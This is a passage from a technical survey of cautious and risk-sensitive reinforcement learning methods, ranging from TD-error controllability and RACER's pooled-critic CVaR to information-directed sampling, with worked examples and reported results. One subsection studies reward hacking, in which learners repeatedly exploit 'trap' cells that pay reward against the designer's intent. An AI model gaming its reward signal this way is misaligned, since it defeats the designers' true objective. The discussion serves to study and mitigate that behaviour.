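Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, detect unpredictability without a model of the environment. An agent with cameras or many sensors may describe its state with thousands of numbers, and learning a model of how they all affect one another takes a lot of computation. But a learner that uses temporal difference (TD) errors to improve its value estimates can also use them as a sign of unpredictability, because if an action's results vary, its TD errors remain large however long the learner trains.

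Gehring and Precup therefore defined the controllability of an action in a given state as the average size of its TD error, ignoring the sign of the error and putting a minus in front:

C = −(average of |TD error|)

The highest possible controllability is zero, for an action whose results always match the prediction. They chose absolute errors over squared ones because a few extreme errors can dominate an average of squares. The learner keeps a running estimate, which it updates after every step:

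new C = old C − α′ × (|TD error| + old C)

This update moves C a fraction α′ of the way towards the negative of the latest absolute TD error. α′ is smaller than the learning rate for the value estimates, so the values settle sooner and add less noise to C. The extra computation is trivial because the learner has already calculated the TD error.

When it acts, the learner usually takes the action with the highest

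estimated value + ω × C

where ω sets the degree of caution. Once the hillside robot has learned that the short route is worth 7, its TD error is +3 on 95% of trips and -57 on the others. The average absolute error is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 57 = 5.7, so C is -5.7. The long route has a C of zero, and the robot takes it if ω is above about 0.18. Before the first fall, however, the errors on the short route shrink towards zero as the estimate approaches 10, and the route looks almost perfectly controllable.

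Gehring and Precup, like Law, kept caution out of the value estimates. A designer who later wants a bolder agent can lower ω without undoing a penalty built into the values. This is an advantage over a variance-penalised objective, but the learned values aren't necessarily optimal. Their experiments used Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, so if caution makes the agent take detours, its value estimates reflect those detours. The agent also learns little about actions that caution keeps it from trying.

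Gehring and Precup argue that the estimates of value and controllability both converge when the policy is fixed. Guaranteeing convergence while the policy improves would require the policy to change slowly and the weight on controllability to fade. They didn't pursue this because they considered it impractical.

### Noise without harm

Gehring and Precup's first demonstration used an 18 by 18 grid with several "slippery" patches. Each ordinary move gave a reward of -1, and trying to leave the grid gave -10. A move out of a slippery cell gave a random reward drawn uniformly from between -12 and 10. The agent started in a random cell, and an episode ended when it reached the goal or after 150 steps. They ran 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each.

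The controllability estimates clearly identified the patches. Agents that used these estimates learned faster than ordinary Sarsa agents, and their returns varied less. This held for several learning rates, and the learned values were most stable at intermediate settings of ω.

But the patches were not dangerous. Their rewards of -12 and 10 averaged -1, the same as the reward for an ordinary move, and nothing in a patch could injure the agent or end the episode. An agent maximizing only average return would have gained nothing by avoiding them. The demonstration therefore shows that the method avoids noise and that doing so can speed up learning, but not that the method avoids harm.

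The outer wall in the same grid is a better test of harm, and controllability fails it. Walking into the wall always brings a penalty of 10, ten times the average penalty for a move in a slippery patch. Because this penalty never varies, the TD error from the reward disappears once the agent has learned to predict it, and walking into the wall counts as highly controllable. Only the ordinary value estimate steers the agent away from the wall.

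The timing of the noise also limits the warning the agent gets. The random reward arrives when the agent leaves a slippery cell, so controllability is lowest inside the patch, where every move is about equally noisy and the estimate is little help in choosing between them. Just outside the patch, the agent gets a weaker signal from the TD errors, which are somewhat larger for stepping in than for stepping elsewhere because the value estimates inside keep fluctuating.

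In their next experiment, Gehring and Precup dealt with a related problem by adding a discounted share of the next state's controllability to the controllability estimate. The agent had to choose between two paths of equal length to a goal. Every step carried a penalty of 1, and every action had a fixed result. But several states looked identical to the agent, as two stretches of corridor might to a robot with a poor camera. Only one path contained a state that the agent could recognise.

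Controllability helped the agent settle on the path with the recognisable state sooner. A moderate weight on it (ω = 0.5) worked better than none, but a very large weight slowed learning because the agent explored too little. Neither path was safer than the other. Both were deterministic, so the unpredictability came entirely from the agent's inability to tell where it was. It seems sensible for a robot with unreliable sensors to prefer places it can recognise, but those places are not necessarily safer.

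### Keeping a helicopter in the air

The helicopter task provides stronger evidence about safety because unpredictability there can lead to an actual failure. A simulated helicopter had to hover over a target point while random winds pushed it. Its state consisted of 12 numbers for position, orientation and motion, and the learner chose among 256 combinations of control settings. At each step, the learner received a penalty based on the helicopter's distance from the target. It received a larger penalty if the helicopter crashed or drifted away, and the size of that penalty depended on how early this happened.

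Gehring and Precup ran each version of the learner 50 times. They tuned the learning rate for ordinary Sarsa, which doesn't use controllability, and kept the same settings for the cautious versions, so the comparison, if anything, favoured ordinary Sarsa. Both cautious versions kept the helicopter in the air significantly longer. With ω at 50, flight times rose sharply early in training, but the learner became too cautious to explore and learned a suboptimal policy.

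They offer two reasons why caution worked for helicopter flight. First, a single bad action can crash a helicopter, while keeping it in the air takes a long series of good ones. Second, the learner can usually return to a situation later, so it loses little by putting off a doubtful action and gains more flying time in which to learn. The first reason would not apply to a task where mistakes do little harm, and the second would not apply where an opportunity comes only once.

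It is less clear that the benefit came from avoiding noise, because TD errors are large both where the wind is unpredictable and where the learner's estimates are poor. Some of the improvement may have come from staying near familiar states, much as in García and Fernández's helicopter method, which returns to a safe policy in unfamiliar territory.

### From choosing actions to training the policy

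Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, applied controllability to agents that learn multi-step skills. An option is a skill such as crossing a room, with its own policy and a rule for when to stop. An existing method, the option-critic, learns the options and the choice between them together. Jain and colleagues added a penalty to what it maximises:

objective = expected return from the start + ψ × controllability at the start

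Jain and colleagues defined controllability as minus the average squared TD error, which counts a rare large surprise far more heavily than the absolute error does. On the hillside, this makes the short route's controllability -171 instead of -5.7. More importantly, they made caution part of the objective, so a safe option-critic agent has it trained into its skills, whereas Gehring and Precup's learner could set ω to zero and act on its values alone. The penalty applies only to an episode's initial state and option, and they suggest extending it to the whole path.

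Jain and colleagues first tested their method on another grid with harmless noise, where the agent had to travel through four connected rooms to a goal worth 50. Ordinary cells gave no reward, and "frozen" cells gave a random reward between -15 and 15, which also averages zero. Over 200 trials, agents with a small penalty (ψ = 0.05) had less variable returns than agents without one. After training, the unpenalised agents used both routes about equally, while the penalised agents favoured the route without frozen cells. Jain and colleagues define safety as fewer visits to undesirable states during learning, but they counted these visits after training, and the frozen cells were undesirable only because their rewards varied.

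In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, which does have a real failure, the right amount of caution led to faster learning and less variable returns. The best setting there was 0.25. Jain and colleagues then trained agents on three Atari games for 80 million frames and averaged their scores over 100 games:

| ψ | *Ms. Pac-Man* | *Amidar* | *Q\*bert* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
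| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

In each game, the best of four cautious settings did better than the single setting without caution. This comparison favors caution, because four settings have more chances than one to score well by luck. In *Amidar* the score falls, rises and falls again as ψ increases, which suggests that differences between training runs account for some of the variation. The gain in *Q\*bert* is only about as large as the uncertainty from averaging over 100 games, although the spread of scores fell by nearly half.

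The losses in *Q\*bert* are much too large to explain this way. Raising ψ from 0.10 to 0.15 cut the score by about 90%, and at 0.25, the best setting for the pole task, the agent scored less than 2% of its score without caution. A designer who took a setting that worked on one task and used it on another could end up with an agent that does almost nothing useful.

### Variance over a whole path

The squared TD error measures only the surprise on a single step. Suppose an agent is three steps away from a frozen cell and will certainly cross it. Once its values are correct, its next step brings no surprise, so its TD error is zero and its controllability is perfect. But its return still varies because of the noise ahead. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) addresses this by penalising the variance of the whole return, which a learner can estimate in the same step-by-step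 way as it estimates value:

variance now = average squared TD error + γ² × variance at the next step

The formula squares the discount factor γ because variance is in squared units. A reward spread evenly between -15 and 15 has a variance of 75. With γ at 0.99, an agent three steps away would estimate the variance of its return at about 71, and so could choose another path before it reached the noisy reward. However, errors in the value estimates carry over into the variance estimate, and these errors are likely to be largest early in training.

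*Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy by its occupancy, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A designer can then penalize any undesirable feature of the occupancy. In the variance-sensitive version, the penalty is the variance of the reward on a single step, across all the steps the policy takes.

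The variance of per-step rewards measures how much rewards vary between steps, not how unpredictable they are. An agent that alternates between rewards of 0 and 10 has high variance even if it knows exactly which reward comes next. The measure therefore favours a steady stream of rewards, and it can penalise a state just because the rewards there are unusually bad.

This happened in their test on a 10 by 10 maze with two routes to the goal. Some cells had much worse rewards than others, and the variance-sensitive policy took the route that avoided them. Over 100 simulated trips, its average return was comparable to an ordinary policy's, and its variance was lower. Unlike the slippery and frozen patches, these cells were bad for the agent. But a penalty on low rewards would also have identified them, so the test can't show whether variance adds anything as a warning.

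A variance penalty also makes optimisation harder. For convex penalties, Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy and that the number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The variance penalty isn't convex, so they solve an approximate version of the problem and prove only that the algorithm comes close to a point where small changes bring no improvement.

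Their algorithm doesn't avoid risk during learning, either. It assumes a simulator that can start from any state and try any action, and it deliberately gives every state-action pair some chance of selection, including those the finished policy will avoid.

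## The case for avoiding bad outcomes, whether noisy or unfamiliar

Most of the penalties in the previous section respond to noise. But early in training, a robot may crash because of something it hasn't learned yet, such as how it handles at a speed it has never tried. The damage is the same whether the cause is ignorance or bad luck. Some researchers therefore want a learner in training to do the reverse of optimism and judge each action by the worst portion of the outcomes it thinks possible.

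### Slowing down when unsure

An early method of this kind lets the robot enter unfamiliar places, but slowly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) tests it on a small drone and a radio-controlled car that avoid obstacles using a camera. A robot needs some collisions to learn what causes them, and slow ones are unlikely to damage it.

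Their neural network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements and produces a number, f, which the logistic function converts into a probability of collision. Kahn and colleagues train several copies of the network on random resamplings of the data, and randomly switch off some of the units in each copy. The copies tend to agree about situations that resemble the training data and disagree about others. The robot then uses an inflated estimate:

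cautious probability of collision = logistic(average f + λ × standard deviation of f)

If the average is -3 and the copies agree, the probability is about 5%. If their outputs have a standard deviation of 2 and λ is 2, the cautious estimate is 73%. The robot multiplies this estimate by the square of its speed to get the expected cost of a collision, so halving its speed reduces the expected cost by three quarters if the estimate stays the same. The robot slows down where the copies disagree and speeds up as they begin to agree.

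The added term penalises only ignorance. If every copy predicts that gusts will cause a crash on 5% of flights, the standard deviation is zero and the estimate stays at 5%.

A cautious robot might have gentler collisions only because it is slow everywhere. To check this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant in a simulated drone task. Small constants made the drone perform worse without making it safer, and a large one made it safer but far too slow. With the standard deviation, the drone had slower collisions during training and could still come close to its target speed, as long as λ wasn't too large. The drone was evidently using the disagreement between the copies to determine where to slow down.

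The results on real machines were more modest. Over five training runs at each setting, the cautious drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but its final performance was worse. The car had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 m/s and performed about as well as the car without the penalty, but that comparison used only two runs at each setting. Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot with overly pessimistic uncertainty estimates will be "perpetually scared". They also note that their method does nothing to seek out successful strategies, so it can get stuck with a poor one.

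### Pooling several critics' predictions

Kahn and colleagues' network predicts only collisions, but *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applies the same kind of caution to the whole return and accounts for noise as well as ignorance. Its learner drives a one-tenth-scale rally car over rough ground as fast as it can without crashing or rolling over. Stachowicz and Levine argue that ignorance contributes more than noise to catastrophic failures during training, but that noise contributes more once the policy has settled.

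RACER separately trains an ensemble of distributional critics, each of which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns. The spread within one critic's prediction represents noise, and disagreement between critics represents ignorance. RACER averages the critics' distributions and scores the action by a CVaR of the result, such as the 10% CVaR.

Suppose the hillside robot has five critics. Four predict that the short route will certainly return 10, and the fifth predicts a 25% chance of a fall, which returns -50. The pooled distribution gives a fall a probability of 5%, so its mean is 7 and its 10% CVaR is -20. If all five critics had predicted a 5% chance of a fall, the pooled distribution and the score would be the same. RACER therefore treats a risk that the critics disagree about the same as one that they all predict.

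Disagreement can only make the score more cautious, because the CVaR of the pool is never above the average of the critics' own CVaRs. To see why, take the worst 10% of each critic's distribution. Together they make up 10% of the pool, and their average is the average of the critics' CVaRs. The CVaR of the pool is the average of the lowest 10% of the pool, and no other 10% can have a lower average. In the example with one dissenting critic, four critics have a CVaR of 10 and the fifth has a CVaR of -50, for an average of -2, compared with -20 for the pool. (Stachowicz and Levine's published proof confuses pooling two distributions with averaging two random variables, but the inequality is correct.)

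Stachowicz and Levine also prove that the gap between the two figures can't exceed a measure of how far the critics' lower tails differ from the pool's. But critics can disagree without producing a gap, as one of their examples shows. Suppose one critic predicts 10 or 5 with equal probability, and another predicts 10 or -5. Their worst halves average 5 and -5, which average to zero, and the worst half of the pool also averages zero. When they generated smoother random distributions, though, the gap grew closely in line with the disagreement.

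A learner can't split CVaR into the next step and the rest the way it can with exponential utility, so the best policy for the CVaR of a whole run may depend on how much reward the learner has already collected. RACER considers only the future return from the current state, which makes the problem manageable but means that it doesn't optimise the CVaR of the whole run.

An ensemble's pooled CVaR can't reflect a failure that none of its critics predicts. After ten lucky trips by the short route, all five critics might predict a return of 10, and the pooled CVaR would also be 10. If the robot has never tried the long route, the critics' predictions for it may vary widely and give it a low score, so the robot stays on the route where it will eventually fall. Avoiding the unfamiliar favours whatever the learner already does, so it protects the learner only if that behaviour is safe.

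### Limits that widen with confidence

RACER deals with this by starting the car at low speeds, which the designers know to be fairly safe. It limits the speed that the policy can request from the motor, and passes each request through a smooth function:

actual command = m + h × tanh((request − m) / h)

Here m is the midpoint of the permitted range and h is half its width. With a range of 0 to 2 m/s, a request for 1.2 m/s passes through almost unchanged, while a request for 4 m/s becomes just under 2 m/s. If the upper limit rises to 3 m/s, the first request still barely changes, but the second becomes about 2.9 m/s. The car can therefore keep what it learned at low speed as the limit rises.

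RACER adjusts the upper limit with the same CVaR score used to train the policy. It raises the limit when doing so improves the worst part of the predicted returns. To prevent overconfident predictions at speeds the car has never tried, training spreads out the critics' predictions for actions beyond the limit and narrows them for actions within it. As the car drives close to the limit, it gathers data there, the predictions become more certain, and the limit can rise again.

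This requires designers to know a set of safe actions before training begins. Stachowicz and Levine consider this reasonable in many settings, since a policy that does nothing is often easy to design, but they acknowledge that it doesn't apply everywhere. For example, doing nothing keeps a stationary car in place but would make a flying helicopter fall.

### Failures in simulation and on a real car

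Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER in three simulated tasks: driving on flat ground, driving on bumpy ground, and running with a two-legged "cheetah" that had to stay upright. They trained each method five times, for 250,000 steps each time, and counted every rollover or fall. The standard learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises average return plus a bonus for varied actions. The table gives the average number of failures during training, followed by the final speed in metres per second:

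| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287; 5.87 | 363; 4.23 | 152; 7.67 |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273; 5.93 | 315; 4.24 | 80; 7.45 |
| Separate critic that vetoes risky actions | 245; 5.91 | 265; 3.99 | 63; 5.12 |
| RACER | 69; 6.81 | 100; 4.59 | 11; 9.61 |
| RACER without the epistemic part | 122; 6.10 | 165; 4.60 | 23; 9.49 |
| RACER without action limits | 108; 6.92 | 152; 4.67 | 26; 9.35 |

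On flat ground, RACER rolled the car about once every 3,600 steps, compared with once every 870 for SAC, and RACER ended up driving faster. It also had far fewer failures than Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an earlier CVaR method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution. A planning method called MPPI did better than RACER on the cheetah task, with about one failure, although Stachowicz and Levine extrapolated that figure from a tenth of the training steps. MPPI had many more failures than RACER on both driving tasks.

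Without the epistemic part, RACER still scores actions by the CVaR of noisy returns and limits its speed. On flat ground, this alone cut failures from SAC's 287 to 122, about three quarters of RACER's total improvement. Adding the epistemic part cut the remaining failures by 43%. So the results support caution about what the agent doesn't know, as an addition to caution about noise and raising speed gradually. The epistemic part made little difference to the final speed except on flat ground, where it raised the average by about 12%.

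One simulated rollover shows how pooling can help. Shortly before the car rolled, only one critic in the ensemble predicted a serious risk of failure. The mean predicted return was still high, but the CVaR had dropped sharply. This warning came too late to prevent the rollover. In another run, the agent detected the danger sooner and recovered by steering in the direction of the roll, as human off-road drivers do.

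To explain why the cautious learner ended up faster, Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare, very low returns easily disrupt ordinary critics, and that a critic with fewer failures in its data can use more of its capacity for ordinary driving. They didn't test this explanation separately, and researchers disagree about whether caution generally helps or harms learning. Extreme caution, which meant scoring actions by the worst 5% or less of returns, made the car much slower.

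They also trained a real car on an outdoor figure-eight course for about 20 minutes, and compared RACER with an earlier system based on SAC:

| Method | Failures | Failures above 2 m/s | Final lap time (s) | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 | 2 | 5.9 | 2.92 |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 | 3.32 |

The difference in fast crashes is expected, since the speed limits keep the car slow while it makes its early mistakes. But Stachowicz and Levine don't state the number of training runs, and their learning curves show only one run for each method. If the two methods were equally likely to fail, six failures would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 2 about 69% of the time. The real-car experiment shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but almost all the evidence that it prevents failures comes from the simulations.

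### Penalties for other kinds of spread

A learner can also become less cautious as it gains experience, without an ensemble. Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, value each state as if an opponent could interfere with the learner's choices, making its worse actions more likely. The opponent can change the action probabilities only by a limited amount:

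allowed change = C / n^η

where n is the number of visits to the state, and C and η are positive constants. In their experiments, C was 1 and η was 0.5, so the limit was 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. (The change is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) Because the limit shrinks towards zero, the learner can be cautious early on and still converge to the policy with the best average return.

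For small changes, this method's effect is close to a penalty on the variance of predicted values across the learner's own possible actions, not on noise or disagreement between models. Suppose the robot is on a ledge where a step forward returns 10 and a step sideways returns -50. If its policy steps sideways 5% of the time, the variance is 171, the same as for the short route, even though the environment is predictable and the robot has learned it perfectly. In a new state where the critic predicts the same value for every action, the variance is zero, so the robot gets no warning. Lack of experience affects only the strength of the penalty, through the visit count.

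The convergence theorem sets the caution to zero in states that the learner has visited less often than average, which are the states where it has the least data. The practical algorithm drops this exception. The theorem's "safety guarantee" ensures only that the learner's value estimates are never too high, so the learner can still fall.

Smirnova and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated walking robots. The standard deviation of the final policies' returns was 76% lower than SAC's for one robot and 78% lower for the other, with no significant change in average return. The robots also moved more slowly and less abruptly. Smirnova and colleagues measured the spread of returns and the length of episodes, but did not report how often the robots fell during training.

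Recent work on exponential utility concerns noise alone. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) addresses the numerical problems that very large and very small exponentials cause. Its critic learns the logarithm of the exponential value, and the algorithm rescales and clips the critic's updates so that a few extreme numbers can't dominate. The objective penalises variability in the return, whether it comes from the reward or from the environment's response to an action, but has no term for the agent's ignorance. The algorithm uses the more pessimistic of two critics' estimates, but this is a standard correction for overestimated values.

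They tested the algorithm on three simulated robots that could earn reward by moving in either direction. Moving far enough one way took a robot into a region where each step added random noise (standard deviation 7 or 10) to its reward. Over ten runs per task, the algorithm mostly avoided these regions, and its average return was comparable to that of other cautious methods. The noise averaged zero, however, so the regions were no more dangerous than Gehring and Precup's slippery patches.

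Granados and Pacheco also used a grid with a cliff, where a cautious setting made the learner take a longer route away from the edge. This shows caution about a real hazard, but only in the finished policy. During the 50,000 episodes of training, the learner chose a random action a tenth of the time, and the robots in the other tests explored by adding random noise to their actions. Neither method becomes more cautious where the learner knows less.

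### Discounting doubtful rewards

The reward signal itself can be a source of ignorance. Reward hacking occurs when a learner earns a high reward in a way that its designer didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that hides rubbish instead of removing it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes that a learner should trust a high reward less when there is doubt about it. The score for an action is

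score = mean value / (1 + λ × (a × model disagreement + b × annotator disagreement))

Model disagreement is the standard deviation of an ensemble's value estimates and represents ignorance. Annotator disagreement is the standard deviation of the rewards that several people assign to the same action. Singha classes annotator disagreement as noise, although it reflects differences between people's judgements, not randomness in the environment. In the main experiments, λ was 2 and both weights were 0.5, so an action with a mean value of 4 and a disagreement of 1 from each source would score 4/3.

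Singha tested this on small grids with a goal worth 10 and "trap" cells that paid 4 but counted against the true objective. Standard learners returned to the traps again and again to collect the reward. In one comparison, the number of trap visits per episode late in training depended on which parts of the method the learner used:

| Learner | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard | 16.2 |
| Estimates both kinds of disagreement but ignores them | 13.5 |
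| Discounts for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty made little difference until the learner used it to choose actions. Discounting for ignorance alone worked better than discounting for annotator disagreement alone, even though the experiment favoured annotator disagreement. The annotators were three simple programs, one of which was designed to give highly variable rewards to the traps, so their disagreement marked the cells that the learner was supposed to avoid. Singha acknowledges that the method still needs testing with real people, who may make the same mistakes as each other. If all the annotators like a harmful action and the ensemble agrees on its value, the score does not flag the danger.

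Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. On the largest grid, one comparison gives 274 trap visits over the last 100 episodes and another gives 10, though both show a reduction of about 93% compared with a standard learner. Singha defines the "alignment gap" as the difference between the observed and true returns. For the full method, these were 9.1 and -4.0, a gap of 13.1, but the paper reports 3.2.

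A more serious problem for anyone using the formula to prevent physical harm is that uncertainty makes a bad action look better, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. An action with a mean value of -50 and a total disagreement of 4 scores -10, which beats an action with a mean of -20 and no disagreement. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. Subtracting a penalty, or using the CVaR of a pooled distribution as RACER does, would avoid this problem.

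### Brave and timid mice

Animals face a similar choice when they find something new, which might be useful or dangerous. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) modelled the behaviour of 26 mice from an earlier experiment, in which researchers placed an unfamiliar object in a familiar arena. At first, every mouse approached cautiously, with its tail behind it. Shen and Dayan classed 12 mice as brave because these mice switched to a confident approach, spent a lot of time with the object and later lost some interest. Another five switched but stayed steadily interested, and nine timid mice never switched.

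The model contains both reasons for caution that RACER combines. A simulated mouse starts with a belief about how likely a predator is to detect it, and assumes this risk rises the longer it stays near the object. It updates the belief after each visit. It also weighs its options by CVaR, so it can give extra weight to the worst outcomes whatever it believes about their probability. It balances these reasons for caution against the reward of learning about the object. A confident approach brings a larger reward, but a confident mouse is less likely to escape if a predator appears.

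With suitable settings, the model reproduced the main patterns in the timing, length and style of the visits. But Shen and Dayan couldn't tell from the behaviour whether a mouse was cautious because it expected predators or because it gave great weight to an unlikely attack, since both can lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, RACER can produce the same score when one critic predicts a bad outcome as when five predict mildly bad ones.

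The difference matters more when the mouse can learn. In the model, a brave mouse starts with a low, flexible estimate of the danger. It soon makes longer visits, and after about ten visits without an attack its estimate is close to zero. A timid mouse starts with a high estimate that changes slowly, so it makes only short visits. No predator ever came, but the timid mice could not learn this from short visits, which reveal almost nothing about the risk of staying longer.

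## The case for seeking the unknown while avoiding noise

The timid mice's caution kept them from learning. Some researchers therefore want a learner to be optimistic about unfamiliar regions but wary of noisy ones, because visiting a region can teach the learner about it but won't make its outcomes less noisy.

### Two reasons to avoid noise

Noisy samples provide little information about the average return. The return from a single trip by the short route has a variance of 171, so the robot needs about 684 trips to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.5. One trip is enough for the long route. A learner with a limited number of trials can learn more by using them where the results are steady.

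Noisy outcomes may also be unsafe, because when returns vary widely, the lowest may come from a crash.

Efficiency and safety often give the same advice about noise, but they can differ. Gehring and Precup's slippery patches were harmless, so efficiency was the only reason to avoid them. A cliff that destroys every robot that steps off it is dangerous but has no noise, so one visit is enough to learn the outcome. Efficiency also stops mattering once the learner knows the average return of a noisy option well enough. At that point, a robot that maximises average return should go back to the short route, where it will fall as often as before. Lucky outcomes also make an average as hard to estimate as unlucky ones do, although only the unlucky ones break the robot.

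*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) lists exploration bonuses and guiding safe actions as separate uses of uncertainty estimates, with Kahn and colleagues' collision avoidance as an example of the second. Papers that recommend avoiding noise don't always separate the two, and several use "risk" to mean noise. It can therefore be unclear whether a method's noise term is meant to improve exploration or safety.

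### Paying for information with regret

Information-directed sampling avoids noise for the sake of efficiency. Russo and Van Roy introduced it for bandits in 2014, and Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, adapted it to arms with unequal amounts of noise. At each step, the learner takes the action with the lowest

ratio = (expected regret)² / information gained

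Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure of information:

information gained = log(1 + ignorance / noise)

Ignorance here means the variance of the learner's estimate of the average reward, and noise means the variance of a single reward. The logarithm is natural.

Suppose two actions both have an expected regret of 1 and an ignorance of 1, but their noise variances are 0.1 and 10. The less noisy action yields log 11, or about 2.40, so its ratio is about 0.42. The noisier action yields log 1.1, or about 0.095, so its ratio is about 10.5. The learner takes the less noisy action, and would still take it if its expected regret were almost five times as large.

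The logarithm measures how much one sample sharpens the estimate. If the learner's beliefs and the noise both follow bell curves, one sample of the quiet action cuts the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.09, an elevenfold reduction, while one sample of the noisy action cuts it only to 0.91. UCB-V, the variance-based bandit rule described earlier, gives a noisy arm a larger bonus because it needs more samples, whereas information-directed sampling gives each of those samples less value.

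Squaring the regret makes it possible to bound the total regret. If the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the regret over T steps is at most √(Ψ × T × total information gained). In many problems the amount to learn is limited, so the total information grows slowly and the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For two common families of reward function, this bound matches the best known bound for upper confidence bound methods.

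The learner doesn't know its true regret, so it uses a cautious estimate, which is the highest plausible value of any action minus the lowest plausible value of the action being considered. Ignorance about an action therefore counts for it, because the learner can gain more information by trying it, but also against it, because its estimated regret is higher.

A learner can also learn about a noisy place without going there. In an example by Nikolov and colleagues, nearby points on a curve have similar heights, but measurements are much noisier in one region. Standard optimistic rules may take many of their samples inside that region. Information-directed sampling picks less noisy points nearby, even if they look less rewarding, and needs fewer samples to estimate the curve accurately. A robot could similarly learn about a windy ledge from a sheltered one, provided the two are alike.

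### Information-directed sampling in Atari games

To use the rule with neural networks, Nikolov and colleagues train ten value estimates that share most of one network. The spread among these estimates represents the learner's ignorance. A distributional critic estimates the variance of the return, which represents noise. The learner divides each action's noise by the average across all actions, then chooses the action with the lowest value of the rule's ratio.

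They tested two versions on 55 Atari games, one with the noise term fixed at a constant and one that estimated it. The scores below put random play at 0% and a human player at 100%:

| Learner | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN (follows one randomly chosen estimate) | 553% | 139% |
| Information-directed, constant noise | 757% | 187% |
| C51 (distributional critic, ε-greedy exploration) | 721% | 178% |
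| IQN (distributional critic tuned for risk) | 1,048% | 218% |
| Information-directed, estimated noise | 1,058% | 253% |

The comparison between the two information-directed learners is the most useful one here. Estimating the noise instead of treating it as constant raised the median score from 187% to 253%. The distributional critic did not affect the features that the rest of the network learned, so it contributed through the choice of actions. The difference between Bootstrapped DQN and the constant-noise version is harder to interpret, because Nikolov and colleagues changed the optimiser as well as the exploration rule. They ran their own methods three times per game.

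Nikolov and colleagues point out that TD learning creates noise even in a predictable environment, because the learner's targets depend on a policy that keeps changing. Noise can therefore matter even in Atari games, which contain little randomness. Avoiding it can speed up learning, but the noise is not dangerous.

Two details confirm that the method isn't built for safety. First, dividing by the average noise removes the size of the danger. On the hillside, the short route has a scaled noise of 2 and the long route has 0, and these figures would be the same if the penalty for a fall were 5,000 instead of 50. (A worse fall would still lower the estimated average return.) Second, the method sets a minimum of 0.25 on the scaled noise. Without it, any action with no noise and a little remaining ignorance offers unlimited information, so the learner can keep choosing it. A robot with this fault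 might stay on the long route forever, which would look like caution, but it would be gathering information about a route it already knew almost perfectly. Removing the minimum changed the mean Atari score by only 23 percentage points.

### How OVD-Explorer scores an action

Information-directed sampling compares every available action, which is impossible when a robot can set each motor to any value in a range. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed *OVD-Explorer* for such continuous controls. They also ran Nikolov and colleagues' method on a simulated four-legged robot by dividing each motor's range into steps. It scored about 500, compared with about 7,400 for OVD-Explorer, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of joints.

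OVD-Explorer trains two distributional critics. Their disagreement represents ignorance, and the spread of their averaged prediction represents noise. From these it builds two bell curves for each action, both as wide as the noise. The optimistic curve is centred on

optimistic mean = estimated mean + β × ignorance

and the pessimistic curve is centred on the estimated mean minus the same amount. (Another version replaces the pessimistic bell curve with the lower of the two critics' predictions at each quantile.) The score is the probability that a return drawn from the pessimistic curve falls below an optimistic return. If the optimistic return is set at its mean, this probability is

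score = Φ(2 × β × ignorance / noise)

where ignorance and noise are standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With β at 1, an action with an ignorance of 1 and a noise of 1 scores 98%. Halving the ignorance lowers the score to 84%, while quadrupling the noise lowers it to 69%. Early in training, the noise estimates are much the same for every action, so ignorance decides. As ignorance fades, differences in noise matter more.

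The estimated mean cancels out of this score. To keep exploration close to useful behaviour, the learner starts from the action its trained policy recommends and shifts it slightly. The published formula for this shift follows the score only loosely. It moves the action in the direction that raises the optimistic return. Noise mainly affects how far the action moves, and can shorten the move by at most about 40% if the optimistic return is again set at its mean. Liu and colleagues also describe using software to differentiate the score itself, which would let noise change the direction too.

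Only the exploring policy uses the score. The trained policy maximises average return. Liu and colleagues distinguish their aim from producing a safe policy, and they avoid noise because it makes learning slow and unstable.

### OVD-Explorer in a noisy room

GridChaos is a square room with a goal in the top right corner. Reaching the goal pays 100 and nothing else pays anything. Each move is subject to random noise, whose strength depends on the part of the room. Liu and colleagues compared OVD-Explorer with DOAC, which is optimistic about ignorance and ignores noise, and DSAC, a distributional version of soft actor-critic with no special exploration rule. They ran each method five times per room, so a score of about 20 usually means that one run in five learned to reach the goal:

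| Noise on the left | Noise on the right | OVD-Explorer | DOAC | DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 59 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 40 | 21 | 0 |
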